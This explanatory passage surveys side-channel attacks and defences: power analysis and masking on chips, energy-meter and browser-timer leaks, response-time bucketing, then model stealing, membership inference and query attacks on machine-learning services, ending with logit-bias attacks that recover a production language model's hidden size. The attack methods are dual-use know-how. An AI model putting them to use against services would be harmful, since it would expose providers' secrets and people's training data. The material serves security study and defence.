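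*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes how designers can add noise by running extra operations or by disturbing the supply voltage directly. Some of this noise may not help, because an attacker can filter out noise that isn't at the same frequency as the signal. Random timing is a weaker defense than added noise. According to Kocher and colleagues, an attacker needs *k*² times as many traces when the signal-to-noise ratio is *k* times worse, but only about *k* times as many when the moment of the lookup is *k* times harder to predict. The attacker can also often realign the traces in software.

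Adding noise increases the current a chip draws during every encryption. Das, Maity and colleagues (2017), in *High Efficiency Power Side-Channel Attack Immunity using Noise Injection*, calculated the increase for an AES circuit from which a key byte could be recovered after about 1,000 traces. Raising that number to 50,000 with noise alone required about 70 milliamps on top of the 19 that the AES circuit itself drew, an increase of roughly 370%. At Tattikota and Immler's rate, collecting 50,000 traces would take 14 minutes.

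Weakening the signal takes less power. Das and colleagues designed a voltage regulator that made the AES circuit's current variations 400 times smaller in the supply line, then added a little noise. This also withstood 50,000 traces, the most they tested, with about a tenth of the extra power. Another option is to build each logic gate so that it draws the same current whatever it computes. One chip of this kind withstood about 21,000 traces, but it used four times the power and three times the area of an ordinary design and ran at a quarter of the speed.

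An attacker may also be able to disable this kind of protection. *Sus-STELLAR* (2024) reports an attack that manipulates the chip's supply voltage until its signal-weakening hardware stops working properly. This cut the number of traces needed by a factor of more than 2,000. The proposed remedy is a detector that responds within 0.8 milliseconds, before an attacker can collect enough traces.

### Splitting a secret into random shares

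Masking aims to remove the difference in power use that exposes the key. The chip splits each secret value into random shares, and no single share reveals anything about the value. Masking protects AES in roughly the way blinding protects RSA.

Suppose the secret value is 5, or 0101 in binary. The chip picks a random number, say 12 (1100), and XORs the two to get 9 (1001). It works with these two shares, 12 and 9, and never handles 5. Next time it might pick 3 (0011), which makes the other share 6 (0110). Anyone who sees only one share sees a number that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15, whatever the secret is.

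The S-box lookup is the difficult part, because the chip must not recombine the shares to do it. One solution is to make a new copy of the table, reorder it using one random number, and XOR its entries with another. The new table then takes a masked input and returns a masked output. The chip has to change the random numbers often, or the attacker can start averaging again.

With perfect masking, sorting traces by a bit of the secret gives two groups with the same average power at every moment, no matter how many traces there are. The attacker then has to look at two moments together. If a secret bit is split into two shares, the shares are equal when the bit is 0 and different when it is 1. The power therefore tends to be above average at both moments or below average at both for a 0, and above at one and below at the other for a 1. The attacker subtracts the average power at each moment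 and multiplies the two results. The product tends to be positive for a 0 and negative for a 1, so she can sort and average products just as she did single measurements. The 1999 paper had already mentioned attacks that combine several points of a trace.

Multiplying the measurements also multiplies their noise. In a simple model, each share moves the power up or down by the same amount and every measurement has independent noise. With *d* shares, reaching four standard errors then takes about

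$$N = 16\left[\left(1 + \frac{4\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d} - 1\right]$$

traces. For one share, which means no masking, this is the earlier formula. Here is what extra shares do on a noisy chip and on a quiet one:

| Shares | Traces if σ/δ = 10 | Traces if σ/δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 6,400 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.6 million | 9 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 15 |

Each additional share multiplies the number of traces the attacker needs by about 400 on the noisy chip, but on the quiet chip even six shares would raise it to only 45.

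Chari, Jutla, Rao and Rohatgi established the general result in 1999, in *Towards Sound Approaches to Counteract Power-Analysis Attacks*. As Kocher and colleagues summarise it, the number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of shares when the noise is high relative to the signal, at least for certain kinds of leak. Masking therefore makes noise more effective. If σ doubles, an attacker needs four times as many traces on an unmasked chip, but about 64 times as many on a chip with three shares.

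### Masked chips that attackers have broken

Power measurements from small processors can contain very little noise. In *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms*, Bronchain and Standaert (2021) attacked masked AES software on two common ARM processor designs. On the Cortex-M0, the software split every value into six shares, but the attack still recovered the whole 128-bit key using fewer than ten traces and a search through about four billion candidate keys, which is easy for a computer. The Cortex-M3 was noisier, and with five shares the attack took 1,000 traces and a search through about 18 trillion candidates.

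Bronchain and Standaert assumed the masking worked as its designers intended, and reduced the noise by combining many points from each trace. They also used profiling, where the attacker first builds a statistical model of how such a device leaks. Their figures therefore can't be fairly compared with the 1,000 traces that Das and colleagues needed for one byte of an unprotected AES key. A closer comparison is with the attack in the 1999 paper, which used a similar kind of model and could find DES keys on most smart cards from fewer than 15 traces. On the Cortex-M0, six shares seem to have added very little protection, and Bronchain and Standaert call masking there "close to ineffective".

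Masking also fails if the hardware accidentally combines the shares. *Rosita++* (2021) describes two ways this happens, glitches and transitions. A glitch is a brief false signal in a circuit whose inputs arrive at slightly different times, and it can depend on several shares at once. A transition occurs when one value overwrites another. If the chip writes 12 (1100) into a register that held 9 (1001), two bits change, the same two that are 1 in the secret, 5 (0101). The current depends on how many bits change, so the attacker can go back to ordinary averaging. Someone reading the program's source code might see nothing wrong, because the program itself never combines the two shares.

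Tattikota and Immler cite a theorem about masking that should withstand any attack combining up to *d* measurements. If transitions leak, the masking is guaranteed to withstand only attacks combining up to half as many, rounded down. For example, three shares should resist attacks that combine two measurements, but with transition leaks the guarantee covers only attacks that use one at a time.

Tattikota and Immler targeted AES-256 software for the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Raspberry Pi published the software in July 2025 as a public challenge, and removed some of its protections the following February because nobody had broken it. The software still used masking, did its S-box lookups in a random order and loaded random values between shares to keep them apart. But its designers used the same third share for the whole block of data instead of picking a new one for each byte,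 and called the result 2.5 shares. Tattikota and Immler argue that this can't give the protection of three independent shares.

They began by comparing traces of one fixed message with traces of random messages, 1.5 million of each. The two sets had clearly different averages, which good masking should prevent. Recovering the key from this difference was harder, and they judged that the software stood up well to the standard attacks that look at one moment at a time. They recovered every byte of the key by combining the part of the trace where the chip chose its random order with the part where it did the lookups. This took a median of about 1.1 million traces, or some five hours of recording. They had to rework the circuit board first, removing capacitors and supplying their own power and clock signal, but they needed no profiling. They didn't establish exactly which flaw was responsible.

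Other masked designs have done much better, and some AES circuits have passed leakage tests with 100 million traces. But a test can miss leakage if its measurements are poor. Tattikota and Immler suspect that the RP2350 software's designers checked it only with a low-cost recorder that takes 250 million samples a second. That rate can capture signals accurately only up to 125 megahertz, and the chip's clock runs at 150 megahertz.

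## Energy meters and clocks that were made coarser on purpose

Tattikota and Immler had to rework a circuit board before they could measure its power use. On many computers an attacker can skip this step, because the processor measures its own energy use and lets software read the result. Web browsers similarly give every page a clock. These readings resemble a language model's stated confidence more than the earlier leaks do, because engineers built them as features and other people rely on them. Intel and the browser makers were reluctant to remove them, so they restricted access or made the readings less accurate.

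### An energy meter open to every user

Intel's processors keep a running total of the energy they use and report it through an interface called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL). The processor relies on this total to stay within its power and heat limits. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* explains that software also uses it, for example to control cooling or to share power among the servers in a rack. On Linux, anyone logged in to the machine could read it by default.

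*PLATYPUS*, made public by Lipp, Kogler and colleagues in November 2020, showed that readings from a processor's energy meter were enough to steal keys. The meter is slow compared with an oscilloscope. It was documented as updating once per millisecond, but the total for the processor's cores actually changed every 50 microseconds. That gives 20,000 readings a second, compared with five million a second from the cheap recorders of 1999.

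Lipp and colleagues made up for this by recording the energy of 10,000 consecutive runs of each instruction they compared and taking the median. Many instructions used recognisably different amounts of energy, and for some the amount also depended on how many 1s their data contained. This allowed correlation power analysis, a variant of the smart-card attack. For each key guess, the attacker predicts how many 1s the chip handled in each encryption, instead of sorting traces by one guessed bit, and keeps the guess whose predictions best follow the measured energy.

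With no special privileges, they recovered AES keys from the Linux kernel and from an SGX enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's administrator shouldn't be able to read. This took 26 hours on a quiet machine and up to 277 hours under realistic conditions. An attacker who already controlled the operating system could also interrupt the enclave's program at exact points, read off its instructions one at a time, and recover an RSA key within 100 minutes.

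In tests, the energy meter on one older Intel processor, from the Ivy Bridge generation, revealed which instructions the processor ran but not the data they used. The meter estimated energy use from the processor's activity instead of measuring it directly, so the small differences caused by the data did not affect its readings.

### Permissions, then a model, then noise

Lipp and colleagues had told Intel about the problem a year earlier, and the response had two parts. The first was a change to Linux, which since version 5.10 has by default let only the administrator account read the energy counters. Cooling software already ran under that account and kept working, but other monitoring tools now need administrator rights. Intel knew of no specific reason for ordinary programs to read the counters, so the restriction had few drawbacks.

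Permissions don't protect an enclave, because the attacker may be the administrator, so Intel changed the readings themselves through updates to the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level software. The changes apply when SGX is on, and since 2021 system software has been able to switch them on separately. Once switched on, they stay on until the computer restarts.

Intel's first version, in 2020, replaced the measured energy with an estimate based on the processor's voltage, frequency and activity, much as the Ivy Bridge meter had done. The estimate could be off by up to 50%, even over a full second. In 2021 Intel went back to measured energy, but added random noise and changed how often the reported figure updates. The standard deviation of the error then fell to typically less than 2% over one second, and was between 5% and 15% over a tenth of a second. A third version, in 2024,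 made the noise on server processors grow with their power use. It also covered another register that reported the same energy total, which the earlier updates had not changed.

Intel gives the example of a program that uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with another. After filtering, either run might show anything from 165 to 185 joules, so a single reading is of little use to an attacker. Many readings could reveal the difference. If the processor simply added a new random error to each reading, spread evenly over a range of 20 joules, the two averages would still differ by 2 joules. About 530 readings would be enough to detect that difference under the four-standard-error rule used for smart cards. Intel says only that the filter "largely" reduces the correlation between the data and the reading.

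The error is smaller over longer intervals because of the same averaging. Someone managing a rack of servers can wait a second for an accurate figure, and so can an attacker who can make the program repeat its work. But the attacker loses detail about short events, which she would need to follow a program instruction by instruction.

The noise affects only the reported figure. The chip's power-control circuits still use the exact value, so the processor runs as fast as before.

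### Rounded clocks in web browsers

Browser makers faced a similar choice over *performance.now*, a function that gives web pages the time in fractions of a millisecond. In Firefox it was once accurate to a nanosecond, which was precise enough for an attack on the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so a malicious page can time its own memory accesses and infer which parts of the cache other programs have been using. Researchers used this method to track a user's mouse movements and network activity from inside a web page.

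*In Search of Lost Time* puts the events that an attacker has to time at around 10 nanoseconds. Browser makers therefore made their clocks coarser, in most cases reducing the resolution to 5 microseconds, which is 500 times as long as those events. Chrome, for instance, rounded the time down to the nearest multiple of 5 microseconds, so almost everything the attacker wanted to time appeared to take no time. Tor Browser, which people use for anonymity, reduced its clock's resolution to 100 milliseconds.

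Rounding the clock stopped the original attack, but in 2017 *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them*, by Schwarz, Maurice and colleagues, showed that rounding had removed much less information than it seemed to. Suppose a clock moves forward in steps of 5 microseconds, and a web page times an operation that takes 3 microseconds. If the operation starts at a random moment, the clock steps forward during it in 60% of runs. The measured time is 5 microseconds in those runs and 0 in the rest, which averages to 3. For an operation of 3.1 microseconds, the clock steps forward in 62% of runs. A single reading can't distinguish the two operations, but over many runs an attacker can tell them apart by how often the clock steps forward.

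A page can also use the edges deliberately, by checking the clock repeatedly until it changes. At that moment, the true time is an exact multiple of 5 microseconds. Schwarz and colleagues first counted how many times a simple loop ran between two edges. If it ran ten times, each pass took half a microsecond. They then started the operation at an edge and, when it finished, counted passes until the next edge. Four passes would mean that 2 of the 5 microseconds were left, so the operation had taken 3.

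Often an attacker only needs to tell a fast operation from a slow one. Suppose the fast one takes 2 microseconds, the slow one takes 2.9, and the clock advances in steps of 10 microseconds. The attacker's page starts the operation just as the clock ticks, then adds 7.5 microseconds of filler work. The fast case ends at 9.5 microseconds, before the next tick, so the clock shows 0. The slow case ends at 10.4, after the tick, so the clock shows 10. In a test with this clock and this difference of 0.9 microseconds, the method classified more than 80% of runs correctly and left the rest undecided.

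Schwarz and colleagues also built clocks of their own. A page can run a second program in the background that does nothing but count, and read the count whenever it wants the time. They made counters out of ordinary browser features, such as the messages that parts of a page send each other:

| Browser (2017) | Official clock | Counting between edges | Adding filler work | Best counter built from messages |
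|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 5 µs | 0.5 µs | 2 ns | 12 µs |
| Chrome | 5 µs | 0.5 µs | 15 ns | 35 µs |
| Edge | 1 µs | 0.35 µs | 10 ns | 20 µs |
| Tor Browser | 100 ms | 15 µs | 2 ns | 15 µs |

The message counters were coarser than the official clock in three of the four browsers, but in Tor Browser they were more than 6,000 times finer. An experimental feature that let two programs share memory gave a much finer resolution, 2 nanoseconds in a test version of Firefox. With it, Schwarz and colleagues could again tell whether data came from the cache. They concluded that even removing the official clock would have made no difference.

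Adding random jitter to a clock protects that clock better than rounding does. If the browser moves each edge by a random amount, an attacker can't align a measurement with it. An experimental version of Firefox called Fuzzyfox did this and aimed to limit every clock in the browser, official or improvised, to a resolution of 100 milliseconds. Schwarz and colleagues found that neither of their edge methods worked on its official clock, but three of the improvised clocks still had resolutions between 2 nanoseconds and about a millisecond. For jitter to work, browser makers would have to find every feature that can serve as a clock, including those nobody has thought of using that way.

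*In Search of Lost Time*, which accompanies a Pass the SALT conference talk, reports that browsers later added jitter to their timers. After the Spectre attacks, which make a processor work ahead on data it shouldn't use, browsers changed their defences again. A 2021 review of browser timers found that this later change made some older cache attacks possible again, and faster.

### Response times in buckets

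Rounding can work when the attacker has no other clock and can't choose where the rounding boundaries fall. A server can round its own response times by holding each answer until the next of a few fixed times. If those are 5 and 10 milliseconds after the request, an answer ready after 3.1 milliseconds leaves at 5, and one ready after 7 leaves at 10. A more precise clock doesn't help the attacker, because the server sends answers only at those times. Researchers call this scheme bucketing, and Brumley and Boneh ranked it below blinding.

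Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*, combined it with blinding, and this gave them a limit on how much an attacker can ever learn. With *b* buckets, *n* measurements reveal at most about

$$b \cdot \log_2(n+1)$$

bits of information about the key.

The limit grows slowly because, with blinding, the chance that a measurement lands in a given bucket depends only on the key, not on what the attacker sends. The order of the measurements therefore carries no information about the key, and the attacker can use only the number that fell into each bucket. Each of those *b* counts is between 0 and *n*, so there are at most (*n* + 1)^*b* possible results. The information they carry, in bits, is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is the formula above.

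With two buckets, 100 measurements produce a sequence of 100 fast or slow answers, which could carry 100 bits. The formula's bound is 2 × log₂ 101, or about 13 bits. Even this is higher than necessary, since the number of fast answers determines the number of slow ones.

Brumley and Boneh needed 1,433,600 queries to recover 256 bits of the prime *q* from an unprotected server. Here is what that many measurements could reveal at most, along with a smaller and a larger number:

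| Measurements | Two buckets, blinded | Five buckets, blinded |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 bits | 50 bits |
| 1,433,600 | 41 bits | 102 bits |
| 1 billion | 60 bits | 149 bits |

With five buckets, the limit reaches 256 bits only after about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ measurements, which would take about 400,000 years at the speed of the attack.

A limit on the number of leaked bits doesn't show how useful those bits are. Another method might find the key from fewer than 256, and an RSA public key already determines the private key for anyone with unlimited computing power. Köpf and Smith (2010) addressed both problems in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*. They gave tighter limits that apply directly to the attacker's chance of guessing the key in one try. They also considered public-key systems in which an encrypted message gives an attacker with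 realistic computing power no useful information about its contents. They proved that this remains true under timing attacks if the system uses both blinding and bucketing.

Neither defence is enough alone. *F-BLEAU* (2019), which presents a method for estimating leaks, notes that earlier work had shown that blinding alone is insufficient. Without buckets, the number of possible response times in the formula is the number the attacker can tell apart. If that number is 1,000, the limit after 1,000 measurements is almost 10,000 bits, which is too high to protect a key.

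Bucketing without blinding fails for a different reason, which Terauchi and Antonopoulos illustrate with a simple example in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*. A program takes a position number from the user, looks at that bit of a secret, and answers quickly if the bit is 0 and slowly if it is 1. There are only two response times, so more bucketing can't help unless it merges them into one. An attacker who asks about each position in turn can read a 1,024-bit secret in 1,024 queries, although the formula would limit the leak to only 20 bits for two buckets and that many measurements.

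The formula doesn't apply because the attacker chose a different query each time, so she can use which answer belongs to which query as well as the counts. Blinding takes away her choice of query. Terauchi and Antonopoulos proved that bucketing protects a system if its ordinary answers are secure in themselves and its timing doesn't depend on the attacker's input, though the timing may still depend on the secret.

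*Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) gives a less extreme example, in which a program's secrets fall into ten groups with different timing behaviour. If response times were grouped into two buckets, an attacker who didn't know the inputs could distinguish only two groups of secrets, but one who could watch how the response time changed from one input to the next could distinguish at least seven.

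Bucketing alone can still slow an attack down. Terauchi and Antonopoulos analysed a login program that works like the door lock described at the start, but checks bits instead of digits. Without bucketing, 64 guesses are enough to find a 64-bit password. If the program rounds its response time up to multiples of a quarter of the time a full comparison takes, the attacker has to get about 16 bits right together before she sees any change. No method is then certain to find the password in fewer than about 65,000 guesses. That is about a thousand times as many as without bucketing, but far fewer than the roughly 2⁶⁴ guesses she would need if the timing revealed nothing.

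Bucketing adds delay because most answers are ready before the server sends them, but it can still have less overhead than constant-time code. Doychev (2016), in *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks*, modelled the choice of countermeasure as a game between a defender and an attacker. In some cases the defender did better with a defence that leaked a little, because it ran faster than constant-time code with no loss of security.

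### Power use that changes the processor's speed

Constant-time code has another weakness, which programmers can't see in the instructions. It runs for the same number of processor cycles whatever the key is, but its running time is constant only if all cycles last equally long. A modern processor lowers its clock frequency when it approaches its power or temperature limit, which makes each cycle longer.

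Power use depends on the data, as it does in a smart card, so the frequency can also depend on the data. A calculation that takes a billion cycles finishes in 250 milliseconds at 4 gigahertz. If data that takes slightly more power to process lowers the frequency to 3.99 gigahertz, the calculation takes 250.6 milliseconds. An attacker can measure that difference over a network, without access to the machine's energy meter.

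Yingchen Wang, Riccardo Paccagnella and colleagues announced this attack in June 2022 and called it Hertzbleed. According to Intel, it affects all of the company's processors, and it also works on AMD's. The noise Intel had added to its energy readings doesn't prevent the attack, because the circuits that control power still use the exact value. Neither company planned a microcode fix. Intel published guidance for developers of cryptographic software on protecting their programs.

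## Numerical scores returned by prediction services

Companies that sell predictions from a machine-learning model face much the same choice as Intel and the browser makers. Honest customers want a score with each answer, but attackers can use it too. The company can return the exact score, a rounded score, a score with added noise, or only the label. Researchers tried most of these options between 2016 and 2024, usually on models far smaller than today's.

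### Copying a model from its scores

In 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers train a model online and send it queries. All four returned precise scores with their answers, and some let a model's owner charge other people for each prediction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a customer could use the scores to copy the model and stop paying for predictions.

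The easiest model to copy was logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total *t*, and turns the total into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees *p* can reverse the last step:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Every score therefore gives the attacker a simple equation in the unknown weights. Suppose the model has two inputs with weights 2 and −1, and a constant of 0.5. Three queries are enough:

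| Inputs | True total | Exact score | Score at two decimals | Total worked out from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.6225 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 1 and 0 | 2.5 | 0.9241 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| 0 and 1 | −0.5 | 0.3775 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

The first row gives the constant, and subtracting it from the other two totals gives the weights. With exact scores, the attacker recovers 0.5, 2 and −1. With scores rounded to two decimals, she gets 0.49, 1.95 and −0.98, and her copy still agrees with the original on almost every input.

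Copying each real model took one more query than the model had inputs, or 41 queries on average, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data.

Decision trees needed a different method because they have no equation to solve. A tree runs each input through a series of tests until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which has a fixed label and score. A score with many decimals usually belongs to only one leaf, so it identifies the leaf that the input reached. Tramèr's group changed one feature of the input at a time and worked out the tree's tests by seeing when the score changed. They copied a 26-leaf credit-rating tree on BigML exactly, using 1,150 queries.

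They then repeated the attacks with rounded scores, and the effect depended on the type of model:

| Model type | Effect of rounding the scores |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with several classes | None at four or five decimals. Two or three decimals made the copies worse, but still far better than copies made from labels |
| Trees that predict a number | None, because the predicted number already identified the leaf |
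| Trees that predict a class | Two trees were unaffected until two decimals. For the others, three or four decimals severely weakened the attack |

Rounding scores protects some decision trees because several leaves then return the same score, so an attacker can't use it to tell them apart. It does little to protect logistic regression, where small errors in the scores cause only small errors in the weights the attacker recovers. BigML already rounded scores to five decimal places, which made no difference for regression models.

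Returning only labels was more effective, though it still didn't prevent copying. The attacker has to look for inputs where the label changes, because they show where the boundary between classes lies. This took about 2,050 queries on average for two-class linear models and 26,000 for regression models with several classes, which is about 50 and 100 times as many as with scores. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, these attacks would cost about $1 and $13. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average for a copy that agreed with the original on 99.16% of the test data, and Tramèr and colleagues weren't sure this was cheaper than paying for predictions. They didn't try to copy trees from labels alone.

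### Finding out who was in the training data

Scores can also reveal whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. Using them this way is called membership inference. If a model was trained on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has cancer. The attack works because models tend to give higher scores to examples they were trained on.

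*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) adds carefully chosen noise to the scores to try to stop attackers from inferring whether a record was in the training data. The defender first trains her own classifier to make this inference from the scores, as an attacker would. For each answer, she looks for a change to the scores that would reduce this classifier to random guessing, and applies it with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a fixed limit. The change never alters the top label, because Jia and colleagues thought that losing even 1% of accuracy could be unacceptable in medicine or finance.

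This defence does not affect attacks that ignore the scores. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) built one in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*. They sent the model many slightly altered versions of a record and counted how often it still returned the correct label. Training examples tend to lie further from the model's decision boundary, so the model still labels them correctly after larger changes. In logistic regression, the distance from the boundary carries the same information as the score, and the researchers expected this to be roughly true of neural networks too.

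They tested the attacks on hospital, shopping, location and census data. Half the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing at random would be right 50% of the time:

| Data | Attack using scores | The same attack against MemGuard | Attack using labels | Simple guess from one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 73.9% |
| Shopping | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 67.1% |
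| Location | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% | 72.1% |
| Census | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

The results in the last two columns are the same with and without MemGuard. The simple guess in the last column takes one query. The attacker says "member" if the model gets the record right and "non-member" if it gets it wrong. Her accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy on training data} - \text{accuracy on other data}}{2}$$

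so a model that is right on all of its training data and 60% of other data allows her to be right 70% of the time.

This simple guess also shows what was wrong with the original tests of MemGuard. An attacker who receives scores also receives the label, so she should never do worse than someone who has only the label. Against MemGuard, the score-based attack did worse on all four datasets, because it had been tuned on models without the defence and relied on a pattern in the scores that was no longer there. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the simple guess as a check on any defence of this kind, which they call confidence masking.

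The attack in the table used 10,000 queries per record. On images, a similar attack used about 2,500 queries, costing roughly 25 cents per image, and matched the best score-based attack. Even with fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks beat the simple guess by four percentage points.

The defences that did work changed how the model was trained. They included differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model, and a strong penalty on large weights. Both reduced the leak from labels as well as scores, but they also made the models less accurate. All of these attacks were easier than they would be on many real services because the researchers, following earlier work, trained the models on small datasets, which the models largely memorised.

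### Noise and misleading scores in a guided search

Rounding scores to one decimal place would hardly have hindered the editor in the leaflet example. Her scores of 0.22, 0.34, 0.33, 0.46 and 0.63 would have become 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, hiding only the swap that lowered the score by 0.01.

Suppose instead that the classifier adds a new random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score. Under the four-standard-error rule used for smart cards, she would need about 44 queries to be sure of the first swap, which raised the score by 0.12, and 6,400 to be sure of the swap that changed it by 0.01. She can tolerate some mistakes, so she doesn't need to be that sure, but when her total is limited, repeating queries leaves fewer versions she can try. If she has 1,000 queries and asks about each version ten times, she can try only 100 versions.

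As with power traces, the protection from noise depends on its size relative to the signal. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) added noise to the inputs and similarly found that protection depended on the ratio between their noise and the changes the attacker made to the input. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) describes output noise as robust even against attackers who average repeated queries.

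More recent figures come from Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. They attacked image classifiers by making small changes to a picture until the classifier got it wrong, with at most 1,000 queries per picture. These are the attack success rates for two well-known attacks on a classifier of small photographs:

| Defence | Square Attack | SignAttack |
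|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Noise added to the picture | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Noise added to the scores | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Scores altered to mislead the attacker | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Adding noise to the scores was a less effective defense on larger photographs. With one common classifier, the noise lowered Square Attack's success rate only from 99.5% to 83.5%, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

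The last row of the table is the group's own defence. It leaves the top label alone and adjusts the scores so that changes that help the attacker tend to look unhelpful. It makes the same adjustment every time it receives the same picture, so there is no random error to average away. The group tested the defence on another classifier, using a version of Square Attack that averages ten answers. The attack succeeded on 24.0% of pictures against this defence and 36.2% against one that multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random number. The test didn't include a defence that adds plain noise to the scores.

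However, attackers may be able to work out how a defence alters the scores. An earlier defence, *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), also used misleading scores. One version reversed the direction of change within fixed intervals. For example, if the top label's true lead over the runner-up is 4 and the interval runs from 0 to 6, the service reports a lead of 2. If the attacker makes a change that cuts the true lead to 3, the reported lead rises to 3, so her progress looks like a setback and she undoes the change.

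Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tried an attacker who notices that she is stuck and starts keeping the changes that seem to make things worse. They also tried two tactics that sometimes accept an apparent setback. The table gives the share of pictures that one classifier got wrong after an ordinary Square Attack and after whichever of the four tactics did the most damage:

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Most damaging tactic |
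|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Noise added to the picture | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Direction reversed in each interval | 20.1% | 82.5% |
| Wave-shaped version of the same idea | 38.3% | 58.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 23.6% | 33.7% |

The defence that performed best against an ordinary attack was the worst of the four against an attacker who adapted to it. Fu and colleagues' own defence divides each interval into many short pieces that alternate between the true direction and the reverse, so the attacker can't rely on either direction. Their tests covered only a few tactics, and somebody may find a better one. They also note that their defence has no effect on attackers who use only labels, because it doesn't change the labels.

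Misleading scores can be a problem for honest users too. Javeri and colleagues' defence changed the scores for a picture by an average of 0.58 in total, as much as lowering the top score from 0.90 to 0.61 and sharing the difference among the other labels. Plain noise changed the scores by less than half as much. The changes don't harm customers who only want the label, but they could seriously mislead those who use the score to decide when to ask a person for a second opinion.

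### Log-probabilities and the size of a hidden layer

In March 2024, two groups showed that log-probabilities from commercial language models revealed facts that the companies had kept secret. Their method depends on the last step before a model produces a token. By then, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden size. The model multiplies this list by a large table of weights to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

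The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size, so the raw scores can't vary freely. Suppose a toy model has a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, with raw scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. Each new text gives different values of *a* and *b*, but the third score is always the sum of the first two. Any complete list of scores can therefore be built by combining two independent ones. The same is true of a real model, but with thousands of lists instead of two. An attacker can find the hidden size by collecting lists until new ones are only combinations of the old ones, then counting the independent lists. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, this method gave 2,047.

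Commercial services didn't return complete lists. OpenAI, for instance, returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But customers could raise or lower the raw scores of tokens they chose with a setting called logit bias, for example to stop the model from using certain words. A large enough increase moved a token into the top five, so the service returned its log-probability, and the customer could subtract the known increase. With enough queries, an attacker could recover the complete list.

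Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole table of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
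| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. The group recovered the table of weights only for the two oldest models, and only up to an unknown change of coordinates, which no attack of this kind can remove. The table is one layer out of many, and the group saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the other layers.

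Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed the same method independently and estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. This figure is partly a guess. They measured a size between 4,600 and 4,650, but settled on 4,096 because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and faulty answers would have made the count too high.

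OpenAI's service sometimes gave different log-probabilities for the same query. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware, each with slightly different results. The gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens was different for each copy, so they used it to identify which copy had answered and collected a complete list from a single copy. Averaging the results would have mixed the copies together. This variation gave no real protection because each query returned one of a few fixed results.

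### What the providers changed

Carlini's group warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services. The paper says only that the changes resembled its own suggestions and made the attack harder or more expensive. One suggestion was to block queries that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, which the group estimated would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

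The attack is still possible without log-probabilities, because a customer can adjust the bias until a different token comes out on top. This is another case of label-only access, and it again takes more queries. The best such method needed 3.7 queries for each token's score, compared with one query for every four tokens when log-probabilities were available. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this extra cost for protection, and warned that the protection might not last. Once somebody has paid for the first few thousand complete lists of scores and published them, anyone else can work out a new list from a small part of it, which cuts the cost by a factor of about 24 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo.

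Both groups noted that removing logit bias altogether would stop the attack, but this would also take away a feature that customers use to control what a model writes. Carlini's group suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of its uses. Finlayson's group pointed out that customers could use log-probabilities to check whether a provider had quietly changed its model, and for this reason they didn't think providers needed to do anything.

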